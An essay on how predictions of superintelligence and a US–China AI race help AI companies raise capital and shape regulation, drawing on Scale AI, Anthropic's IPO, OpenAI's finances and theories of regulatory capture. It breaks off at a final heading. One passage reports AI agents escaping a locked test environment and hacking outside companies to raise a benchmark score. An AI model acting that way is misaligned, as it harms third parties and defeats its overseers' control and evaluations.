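# How talk of superintelligence and a race with China serves AI companies' funding and lobbying

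## The companies, their claims and what they want from investors and governments

Leaders of the American companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) say that machines far more capable than people may exist within years, that such machines could do catastrophic harm, and that the United States must build them before China does. They say this to investors, Congress and the public while their companies raise very large sums and lobby over the laws that will govern them. Critics say the claims help with both fundraising and lobbying, and some say that is their purpose.

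### An advertisement in The Washington Post

Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full page of The Washington Post on January 21, 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. His advertisement read, "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war." A code below the text linked to a letter. Scale AI was then worth $14 billion, according to *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025).

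The letter, which Scale AI published in full, is about China. Wang told the president that American leadership in AI was at risk. He wrote that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were. He also wrote, without citing a source, that the Chinese government spends about ten times as much as the American government on putting AI to use. He did not mention superintelligence or warn of catastrophe.

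Wang wanted the government to divide its AI money as big technology companies do, with 60% for computing power, 30% for data and 10% for algorithms, and then to outspend China. By his count, about 90% of federal AI money went to algorithms. He wanted every federal agency to be "AI-ready" by 2027, with its data in a form that AI systems can use. He also asked for a task force to review regulations that affect the AI workforce, a plan for very cheap energy, and safety rules written sector by sector, with government standards for testing the most advanced models.

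Scale sells data, and began by hiring people to draw boxes around pedestrians in street photographs so that self-driving cars could learn to recognise them. It later supplied human labour to chatbot makers, and it also tests how well their models perform, as O'Brien (2025) explained in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*. The requests on data and on AI-ready agencies therefore match Scale's main product fairly closely, and the one on testing standards is close to another of its services. The energy plan would help Scale only by helping its customers.

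Scale later received some of what Wang had asked for. In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a five-year agreement with the company worth up to $100 million. The first project under the agreement was a $40.7 million commitment to supply "AI-ready data", according to Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025). In May 2026 the agreement's ceiling rose to $500 million, which Harris (2026), in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, described as "total potential value". Actual payments may be much lower.

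No public evidence shows that the letter brought Scale the contract. Scale had already won a Pentagon deal in 2022, worth $249 million according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The Pentagon was also buying widely. In July 2025 its AI office announced awards to several leading AI companies at once (CDAO, 2025), so it might well have hired Scale without the letter.

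Albergotti, who interviewed Wang for the news site Semafor, expected a cynical reaction and called it "a huge mistake" to dismiss such ideas as self-interested hype. He reported that Wang grew up in Los Alamos, where his parents were physicists at the national laboratory, and that Wang had long warned of China's rise in AI, which is some evidence that he is sincere. But the reason Albergotti gave was that ignoring AI could be dire for the country, which may be true but doesn't show what Wang's motives are.

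Two months later Wang co-wrote a paper with a very different emphasis from the advertisement's. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a race for dominance through AI endangers all states. A government that hurries may lose control of its own system, and one that succeeds threatens its rivals' survival, so the rivals have reason to sabotage the project first. In January Wang had told Albergotti, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal." The two positions can be reconciled, since Wang and his co-authors also want America to make its own chips and adopt AI weapons, and object mainly to attempts to monopolise AI.

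### AGI, superintelligence and frontier developers

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Journalists often treat the two as synonyms despite the large gap between them, as O'Brien did in describing the "superintelligence" team that Wang left Scale to join at Meta in June 2025. A machine that matches a competent accountant, programmer and lawyer would disrupt the labour market, but most of the talk of extinction or permanent military dominance concerns AI far more capable than that.

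Definitions of AGI vary, and for some years a lot of money depended on which one applied. The charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early backer, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison (2026) traces the history of this clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. By 2023, according to documents that reached the press, the two companies had agreed to define AGI by earnings, as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would decide whether AGI had arrived. In April 2026 they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would no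 longer depend on technical progress, and Willison concluded that the clause was dead.

Five months after that, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing on a new model by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He believed that the company had reached AGI but left users to judge whether the model qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, agreed that AGI had arrived, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports these remarks along with the doubts of Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney who expected an eight-year-old to beat the model at some trivial task. Both sides may be right by their own definitions, so an investor who hears that AGI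 is two years away, or already here, learns little unless the speaker says which definition applies.

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, are companies that build the most capable AI models. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a frontier developer more precisely as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That total includes later rounds of training as well as the first, according to the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. Much of the loudest talk about China comes from suppliers, investors and contractors that are not frontier developers themselves, such as Scale AI, which supplied them.

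### Three claims that people run together

Speakers often make three claims together: that superintelligence is near, that it may be catastrophic, and that China may get it first. Each can be true without the others, and many people hold only one or two of them.

Wang's letter made only the China claim, and several Trump administration officials have in effect done the same. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. David Sacks called AGI "overhyped" while he was in charge of White House AI policy, according to Fortune (2025). Yet both men served a government that opens its AI plan by declaring a race for global dominance. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, comes closer to making all three claims. He expects powerful AI soon, wants a federal agency able to block dangerous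 models, and warns that China could overtake America if it builds such systems first.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos and finds similar divisions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and wants an international effort to halt or strictly regulate its development. The investor Marc Andreessen presents AI as a source of abundance and regulation as the enemy. The Distributed AI Research Institute sets aside both visions and focuses on the harm AI does to marginalised people now. The comparison cannot show how common each view is, because it covers only one text from each camp, but it does show that those who warn of catastrophe can also demand a halt to development, which no company racing China would welcome.

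Speakers also mean different things by winning the race with China. For Amodei, the prize is powerful AI itself. For Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a matter of market share. Wang's letter was about agencies and armed forces using AI. These goals call for different policies. Someone who expects a single decisive invention has reason to keep advanced chips from China, while someone who wants the world to run on American products has reason to sell chips there.

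### What the companies want

The first thing AI companies want is capital. In its March 2025 comments on the government's plans for AI, OpenAI wrote that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it." If that holds, each equal step in capability multiplies the resources required by the same factor. If that factor were ten, a company that had spent $1 billion would have to spend $10 billion on the next step and $100 billion on the one after. Few businesses can pay for that out of sales, so they depend on investors who expect an extraordinary result.

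Much of the money goes to chips, data centres and electricity, and governments can help with permits, power lines and purchases. OpenAI has urged Washington to secure "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff for running advanced models. Government contracts also bring the companies revenue and prestige. OpenAI also wants freedom to train its models on copyrighted work. In its March 2025 comments, it mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and cited competition with China as a reason both to loosen copyright rules and to speed up construction.

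The companies want different things from regulation at different times. Many want few rules, and many also want uniform ones, which in the United States means preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. Some ask to be regulated. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that by the summer of 2026 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all published proposals for outside testing of the most advanced models. Amodei would give a federal agency power to block a release. Hassabis prefers a standards body that the industry funds and the government oversees, with voluntary reviews at the start. Altman proposed an American-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. All three companies already employ the lawyers and security teams that certification would require, while most start-ups do not. Economists use the term "raising rivals'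 costs" for when a firm supports a rule that burdens it because the rule burdens its competitors more.

The table, based mostly on Transformer's reporting, shows how the companies' interests differ. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic.

| Group | How it earns | What it has asked for | Where its interest differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-model developers (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Paid access to models they keep private | OpenAI: computing power, government customers, use of copyrighted work. Anthropic: tighter limits on chip sales to China | Can afford certification that smaller rivals would struggle to pay for |
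| Open-model developers (Meta with its Llama models, as of 2025) | Other business, chiefly advertising; the model is free | Through a group it funds: no patchwork of state laws | Cannot recall a model once others have copied and altered it, so liability for misuse weighs more |
| Chip makers (Nvidia) | Hardware sales | Looser export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips abroad | Gains from every buyer, Chinese ones included |
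| Investors (Andreessen Horowitz) | Growth in the value of companies they part-own | Defeat of California's 2024 safety-testing bill | Owns stakes in start-ups, for which fixed compliance costs are heaviest |

These groups overlap, and their members do not always act as the table suggests. In August 2025 Brockman joined Andreessen Horowitz in launching a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections, to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda". Within a year his colleague Altman was proposing international certification. The claims also do not all serve one shared industry interest. A warning of catastrophe that leads to licensing could help Anthropic and hurt a start-up in Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio. Anthropic uses the China claim to argue for export controls, while Nvidia uses it to argue against them.

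### Regulatory capture and the self-interest reading

The standard theory of why firms might welcome regulation comes from the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The state can give a firm subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and support prices. A small group of firms with much at stake will spend heavily to obtain these favours, while the cost to each member of the public is too small to be worth a fight. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the regulated industry, or its leading firms, at the public's expense. Whether a rule that a company asks for amounts to capture depends on what the rule does and whom it affects.

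On the self-interest reading, AI companies make or amplify claims about superintelligence or China because the claims bring money or favourable rules. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He argues that by warning of disaster, executives cast themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment and light regulation. Part of his own evidence fits this argument poorly. He complains that President Biden's 2023 order on AI placed its most forceful obligations on the largest models, making their developers share technical information with the government. Those developers include the people giving the warnings, so in that case the talk brought them more oversight.

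People who call a company's claims self-interested may mean any of three things, in rising order of strength:

- Benefit: the claims happen to help the speaker.
- Amplification: the benefit explains why the speaker makes them so loudly, or picks these claims over others.
- Disbelief: the speaker does not believe them.

Wang's advertisement easily supports the benefit version, since anyone can compare his requests with Scale's list of products. Amplification is harder to establish because it requires a pattern in which companies make claims more forcefully when money or a bill is at stake, or change them with the audience. Wang left superintelligence out of a letter to the president but put it in the title of a paper for strategists. That is consistent with amplification, but also with ordinary tact toward an administration that wanted to hear about winning. Amplification doesn't require anyone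 to be cynical, since a company whose staff hold many sincere opinions will tend to publicise the ones that help it.

The advertisement is no evidence that Wang disbelieves its claims. An executive who sells data to the government would profit from the same full-page newspaper advertisement whether he was convinced that China was about to pull ahead or privately sure that this was nonsense. A motive to mislead is a good reason to look for private messages that contradict the public ones, or for conduct that makes no sense if the speaker means what he says. The public record contains neither in Wang's case.

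## How predictions of superintelligence help raise money

Frontier developers have usually needed more money than they earn from customers, and predictions of superintelligence give investors a reason to provide the rest. Such predictions lead investors to imagine a larger market, and they invest for a small chance of capturing it. The company spends the money on chips and staff, which leads to better models and makes its next prediction easier to believe.

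Anthropic's preparations to go public in 2026 show how predictions of superintelligence can help raise money. In August, *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026) examined a Wall Street Journal report that the company was preparing to tell investors its "total addressable market" exceeded $30 trillion. A total addressable market is the yearly revenue a company would have if it won every possible customer. Anthropic's estimate was about the size of the American economy because the company reportedly counted all the work that AI models could do, not just what businesses spend on software. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Nolan that if a model replaces a programmer's work from start to finish, its market is the programmer's wages. This way of estimating the market assumes something close to AGI. Superintelligence would make the market even larger by adding work that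 no human can do.

In late May, Anthropic closed a funding round in which investors put in $65 billion at a reported valuation of $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* (2026). On November 19 it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever. The shares were priced at $83 and closed that day at $97.17, which made the company worth about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

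Much of the money will go on computing power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, and put the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Companies can then use better models as evidence for their next forecast. In a June paper, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, and argued that AI was approaching the point of improving itself. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now placing self-improvement at the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

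No one has to lie for these forecasts to raise money. A false forecast can do so as well as a true one, at least until the company has to show better models. However, by Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it, so customers' payments had evidently covered most of its spending. So far, investors' money has served less to pay Anthropic's bills than to back its promises to buy far more computing power than it could otherwise afford.

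### The sociology of expectations

Sociologists were studying this sort of process well before chatbots. The sociology of expectations studies the effects that promises about a technology have before anyone knows whether they will come true. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) proposed a framework for the field in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* describes the field's subject as the informal production and circulation of expectations in science and technology.

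In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) recommended a shift from "looking into the future to looking at the future", to learn how people use expectations about the future to gather resources, coordinate work and manage uncertainty. They drew on Harro van Lente, who treats a technological promise as a kind of unspoken contract that attracts attention, guides effort and makes actions legitimate. Someone who accepts money on the strength of a promise then has to show progress towards it, and the promise shapes what counts as progress.

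Brown and Michael studied how hopes for transplanting animal organs into people had changed. They interviewed researchers, officials and surgeons, and held discussion groups with the public. They argued that promises matter most when a field has not yet sold anything and must keep attracting investment. But failed promises had badly damaged the reputations of some industries, so innovators are torn between exaggerating a field's prospects and toning down the claims before they drive investors away.

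Researchers in this field, on principle, don't judge whether a forecast is correct. Their work can therefore help explain why a claim about superintelligence might raise money, but it can't show whether the claim is wrong or the speaker insincere.

### What a small chance is worth

A small chance of an enormous outcome can be worth more than a good business. Suppose that a company will be worth V0 if AI turns out to be an ordinary industry, and V1 if the company builds superintelligence and keeps the profits. If investors put the chance of the second outcome at p, the company's value today is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

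V = (1 − p) × V0 + p × V1

Suppose an AI company would be worth $100 billion without superintelligence and $10 trillion with it. If the chance of superintelligence is 2%, the ordinary business contributes $98 billion to the company's value and that chance contributes $200 billion, for a total of $298 billion. If the chance is 10%, the contributions are $90 billion and $1,000 billion, and the company is worth $1,090 billion with the same products, customers and staff.

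| Chance of superintelligence (p) | Value of the company | Share of the value that depends on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 billion | none |
| 2% | $298 billion | 67% |
| 5% | $595 billion | 84% |
| 10% | $1,090 billion | 92% |

Each percentage point added to p raises the company's value by $99 billion. Doubling the ordinary business, from $100 billion to $200 billion, would add $98 billion when p is 2%. An executive can therefore raise the share price about as much by persuading investors to move p from 2% to 3% as by doubling the ordinary business, and persuading them probably takes less effort.

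The predicted date of superintelligence matters too, because V1 is a value today and investors discount money that arrives later. If they want a return of 15% a year, a company that will be worth $40 trillion in ten years is worth about $10 trillion now. If it will reach $40 trillion in five years, it is worth about $20 trillion now. Moving the predicted date five years closer therefore roughly doubles V1, even if nobody thinks superintelligence has become more likely.

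Real investors would pay less than the prices in the table, because the formula assumes that they don't mind risk and leaves out the later funding rounds that would shrink an early investor's share. The price would still depend heavily on p.

Predictions of superintelligence are also very hard for outsiders to check. No company has built superintelligence, so there is no record of successes and failures from which to estimate the odds. People who have seen a developer's unreleased models have the best information, but they usually own shares in the company. It is unclear what would even count as success. Cole Donovan, a former White House science official, complained in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* (2025) that nobody knows how to measure a superintelligence.

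If superintelligence fails to arrive by the promised date, that will reveal little about which investor's estimate was better. An investor who gave it a 2% chance was 98% confident it would fail to arrive, and one who gave it 10% was 90% confident. Yet in the example, the second would have paid more than three times as much for the company as the first. A long series of forecasts could show which of them estimates better, which is one reason to keep count of whether past forecasts came true.

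### Whether bold visions raise money

The arithmetic shows how a forecast could influence a rational investor. *Do Disruptive Visions Pay Off?*, by van Balen, Tarakci and Sood, tests whether bold visions bring in money, using data on Israeli start-ups looking for their first round of funding. The study covered 918 start-ups, according to their 2018 summary, *Disruptive Startups Get Funding More Easily, but Less of It*. The researchers measured how strongly each start-up's account of its future promised to upend its market, then compared the start-ups' funding.

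A start-up whose vision was one standard deviation more disruptive had 22% higher odds of getting funded, which would raise a 20% chance to about 23%. But if it was funded, it received 24% less, or about $87,000 less in a typical seed round and $361,000 less in a series A, the larger round that usually comes next. A randomised online experiment produced the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the pattern came from some other difference between start-ups that the data missed. The experiment also suggested that the reason was that disruptive visions made people expect extraordinary returns.

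To explain why investors who expect extraordinary returns would invest less, UC Riverside (2018), Sood's university, compared a small early stake to an option, which lets the investor put in more once the risks are clearer. Sood advised founders who wanted large sums that "perhaps you should keep your disruptive plans quiet." The two effects together support this advice, because even if the chance of funding rose by the full 22%, a cheque 24% smaller would leave a start-up with about 7% less money on average.

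This casts doubt on the idea that grand predictions explain the sums AI companies raise. The study's effect sizes may not apply to these companies, because its figures imply a typical series A of about $1.5 million, and Anthropic's May round was more than 40,000 times as large. The reasoning about options carries over better, since it applies to any investor who can wait. It suggests that a bold forecast helps a company get its first investment, while the very large ones come after results.

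### Safe Superintelligence and the Aschenbrenner fund

Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, before it had any results to show, and investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, started the company with two partners in June 2024. They announced that safe superintelligence would be its first product and that it would sell nothing until then.

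With no sales to explain that price, this looks like the clearest case of a forecast raising money, though investors did not have to think the forecast likely to come true. If V0 is zero and V1 is $10 trillion, a price of $32 billion implies a chance of about one in 300. An investor could think Sutskever almost certain to fail and still find the shares worth buying. Some of the money was presumably a bet on Sutskever himself, one of the best-known researchers in the field. A founder without his record could hardly have raised it by making the same prediction.

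The AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used a forecast to start an investment business. A few months after OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, he published *Situational Awareness*. The book-length series of essays argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that superintelligence could follow soon after. He then set up a hedge fund of the same name, which was managing more than $1.5 billion by August 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal.

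The essay clearly helped Aschenbrenner raise money, since he was known for it and had no record as a professional investor. But his clients may have invested without expecting superintelligence. The fund has invested largely in companies that supply the AI boom, such as chipmakers and electricity producers, which can prosper as long as AI developers keep spending. A client who rejected the essay's prediction for 2027 but accepted its forecast of the industry's spending had good reason to invest.

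### How much do sales explain?

OpenAI and Anthropic do have products, and by late 2026 investors could compare their accounts. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Its revenue rose by 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026 alone, then stopped growing. At the end of November, annualized revenue was about $50 billion, nearly 20% below target, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). The company expected to use $45 billion of cash that year.

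Investors were hesitant to fund OpenAI. By early December, the company had found about $11 billion of the $20 billion it was trying to raise at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having already lowered its target, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told staff that it would list its shares in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026), but by December it no longer planned to list before 2027.

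Anthropic's accounts looked much healthier. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses on record, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that convert into Anthropic shares rose in value along with the shares. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

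The table compares what investors paid, or declined to pay, with each company's revenue. The revenue figures are only roughly comparable. Landymore (2026) explained in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI's figure includes a projection of how much customers will use its products. Anthropic's May figure comes from Fortune (2026), and its November figure is four times the third-quarter revenue that Mowshowitz cited.

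| | Anthropic, May 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $965 billion | $1.5 trillion at the offer price | $1.25 trillion sought |
| Revenue, as a yearly rate | $47 billion | $67 billion | $50 billion |
| Valuation divided by revenue | 21 | 22 | 25 |
| Money raised | $65 billion | $81 billion | About $11 billion of $20 billion |

Talk of superintelligence is not enough to fill a funding round. OpenAI had trouble filling one even though Brockman had welcomed users to "the AGI era" only in September. OpenAI and Anthropic both make very large predictions, but investors favoured Anthropic, which had growing sales and positive cash flow. Anthropic's valuation also moved roughly in step with its revenue, rising by about 55% between May and November while revenue rose by about 43%.

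That explains the changes in price better than the level. Investors who pay twenty-odd times yearly revenue for a company must expect it to grow a great deal, but this may be ordinary business growth. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated what a buyer would earn at a price of $2 trillion, somewhat above what the market later paid. It assumed that after 2027 Anthropic would grow as quickly as Google's parent company did in its best decade. If revenue in 2027 reached $193 billion, the buyer would earn between 11% and 14% a year. If it reached only $82 billion, the buyer would earn less than 5% a year, which is worse than lending to the American government. The six quarters of accounts available were too few to show which revenue figure was more likely.

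A buyer at these prices therefore has to expect extraordinary sales, but not superintelligence. Some buyers surely expect such sales because they expect superintelligence, but the price does not show their reasons. Other investors may hardly be judging the companies' predictions. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that most large institutions would in effect buy a share of the whole AI sector, much as an index fund buys a share of the whole stock market.

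Professional investors also discount the grandest claims. Brunicki told Nolan that they would treat a $30 trillion market as a kind of mission statement and build their own models from contracts and products. They would pay more attention to Anthropic's reported ambition to reach nearly $200 billion in yearly sales by the end of the decade, which is less than 1% of the $30 trillion. He thought small investors were more likely to believe the headline figure. If so, forecasts may matter more once the public can buy a company's shares, although small investors can also read its accounts.

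Donovan, a longtime supporter of fusion energy, recognises the talk of superintelligence as a familiar promise that "utopia is just one round of investment away." The comparison with fusion fits Safe Superintelligence reasonably well, but not OpenAI and Anthropic, because they have tens of billions of dollars in yearly sales and no fusion company ever has.

### Do warnings put investors off?

Executives who predict superintelligence often add that it could kill everyone. The formula suggests that this warning may do little to deter investors. Suppose investors who put p at 10% come to believe that superintelligence, if it arrives, has a one in ten chance of destroying everything, including their shares. The part of the company's value that comes from superintelligence falls from $1,000 billion to $900 billion, and the company's total value falls 9%, from $1,090 billion to $990 billion. If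 the same warning had also convinced them that the technology was powerful enough to raise p from 2% to 10%, the company would still be worth far more than before. Extinction would also wipe out every other investment, so the danger gives investors no reason to buy shares in other companies instead.

A slowdown is a more practical worry for shareholders, because it delays their returns and later returns are worth less. It might also save them money. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggested that spending billions on a race for the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

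Warnings about AI did not appear to frighten investors in 2026. Anthropic called for a coordinated "slowdown or pause" in June, and Amodei argued for slower development again in September. In November the company's listing raised more money than any other in history. Dave Karpf, who accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public." No one knows what the shares would have sold for without the warnings, but if the warnings lowered the price, Anthropic evidently found the discount acceptable.

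Anthropic worded its prospectus carefully for investors. Nolan reported that it mentions "existential risks to society" alongside a coming "age of miracles". Mowshowitz, who takes the danger of extinction seriously, thought that the prospectus played it down a good deal and tried to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. That is some evidence against the idea that warnings of doom are mainly a device for attracting capital, since a prospectus would be the obvious place to use them. But the amplification version of the self-interest reading also predicts that a company will adjust its message for different audiences, here by emphasizing the promise and playing down the danger. The muted tone may also be due to lawyers, who write much of any prospectus and seldom write in the style of Amodei's essays.

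### Separating forecast money from sales money

The evidence so far mixes the effects of forecasts with those of products, reputations and accounts. Timing could help to separate them. If forecasts draw money, share prices should rise after a prominent prediction that comes with no new product or sales figures. Prices clearly do move on news about sales. AI shares fell on December 3 after The Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's missed target, according to Constantin. Anthropic's shares now trade every day, so researchers could test whether they rise after its executives' predictions. They would need many cases, because prices also move for other reasons on any one day.

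A cleaner test would be an experiment in which researchers give professional investors the same accounts for an AI company, add a passage predicting superintelligence to half of the copies, and ask how much they would invest. Van Balen and his colleagues have shown that this kind of design works for start-ups. A version with larger sums and real revenue figures would show whether the prediction still affects how much investors would invest when they can see the company's sales.

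Private documents would be stronger evidence than either. In one that has already reached the press, Brockman told OpenAI's staff in early December that near-term revenue was now the company's most important measure, ahead of the number of users, and that they should plan for the next six months instead of the next two years. Constantin reported that he gave the reason himself, which was that OpenAI would face "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics" once its shares were on sale to the public. Brockman, at least, expects buyers of the shares to examine OpenAI's sales closely. The slides that companies showed to earlier, private investors, and the spreadsheets those investors built from them, would show how much of the price the investors attributed to superintelligence.

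## How warnings of catastrophe can favour the companies that give them

Warnings of catastrophe can help an AI company even if they do little for its share price. They advertise how powerful its product is, and they make those who give them the obvious people for governments to consult. They also build support for rules that competitors may find harder to meet, and they may draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Critics often make all four charges together, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

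### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He meant criticism that accepts an industry's boasts but presents them as threats instead of promises. For example, a critic who writes that a social network can control its users' minds repeats what the network tells its advertisers, and may never check whether it is true. Vinsel was complaining about critics, but AI companies often make the frightening claims themselves. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied his idea to that case.

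A warning about an AI model can also advertise it when the danger comes from the model's ability to do difficult things, because customers pay for that ability. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model skilled at breaking into computer systems, had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved that AI models were now "tools of global and national strategic consequence". A bank or defence ministry that reads this learns about Anthropic's product as well as the threat.

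A warning that a model disobeys its makers is much worse advertising than a warning about how capable it is. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training. The agents were clearly capable, but few businesses want to buy an agent that hacks other companies to raise its test score. Criti-hype therefore better explains warnings about a model's capabilities than warnings that its makers cannot control it.

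A warning can be true even if it also advertises the company's product. The security flaws that a model finds are real whether or not finding them helps sell subscriptions. The sensible response to criti-hype is to check the claim, which outsiders can do far more easily when the claim is about hacking than when it is about extinction.

### The person who warns becomes the adviser

On May 16, 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong it could "go quite wrong". He asked Congress to create an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such an agency. Altman replied, "I love my current job," but offered to send the senators recommendations.

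The exchange shows how easily a warning can lead to an advisory role. The danger is new and technical, and most of the people with inside knowledge of the strongest models work for the companies that a new agency would regulate. Amodei concedes in his June essay that regulators often lack the information they need. A government that takes the warnings seriously will probably have to ask the companies for it. Regulators of medicines and aircraft also depend on manufacturers' data, but this does not always lead to regulatory capture, partly because the regulators employ experts who can contradict the manufacturers.

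The law professor Zephyr Teachout suspects that AI companies want a new, specialised regulator because "new regulatory regimes are far easier to control than old ones". In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Teachout also offers two less cynical explanations. People in the technology industry are used to getting their own rules, as internet platforms did when Congress shielded them from many lawsuits in the 1990s. And people who are good at forecasting and modelling threats may know very little law.

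Teachout would rely more on existing law, such as lawsuits over dangerous products and enforcement by state attorneys general. Companies would then have less influence, because they would face many courts and officials instead of one agency. Teachout expected investors to refuse to fund a company that told them its product might destroy civilisation, but two months later investors eagerly bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings in its prospectus. Liability is also a weak deterrent to the worst outcomes, because they could leave no one to sue.

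Companies can influence the law through technology as well as through advice. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that the techniques AI companies present as answers to concerns about privacy, fairness and safety have an "ulterior function" as "mechanisms of legal influence". These techniques include encryption, synthetic data, model evaluations and alignment, which is the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. For example, a company that trains a model on synthetic data can argue that privacy law does not apply to it because it no longer handles anyone's personal data. A company that has written its own tests for dangerous abilities can offer them to legislators as a ready-made standard, or argue that they make a legal standard unnecessary.

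A safety technique can work and still help the company offering it to influence lawmakers. Lawmakers who want the benefit without the influence need someone outside the company who can tell whether the technique does what the company promises. Without that check, they are accepting the technique in place of oversight.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists* is the best-known account of how moral and commercial motives combine in support of regulation. The title refers to laws in the American South that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close that day.

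The two groups did not need to cooperate. The Baptists supplied a public argument that politicians could repeat with pride, and the bootleggers supplied quieter support. Yandle thought that regulation was more likely to pass and to last when it had both kinds of backer. His account also explains why the details of a rule matter. The Baptists wanted less drinking, but the bootleggers needed a law that closed the shops without reducing demand for alcohol. When a rule has both kinds of supporter, its details often show which of them had more influence.

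In 2023 Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's comparison to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast people who sincerely feared AI as the Baptists, and executives who stood to profit from a government-protected cartel as the bootleggers. His firm invests in start-ups, so he had an interest in the outcome too. The comparison fits AI imperfectly, because in Yandle's story the moral and commercial backers are different people. An AI executive can both fear the technology and gain from the rule, and may not know which motive counts for more.

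### What a compliance bill does to competitors

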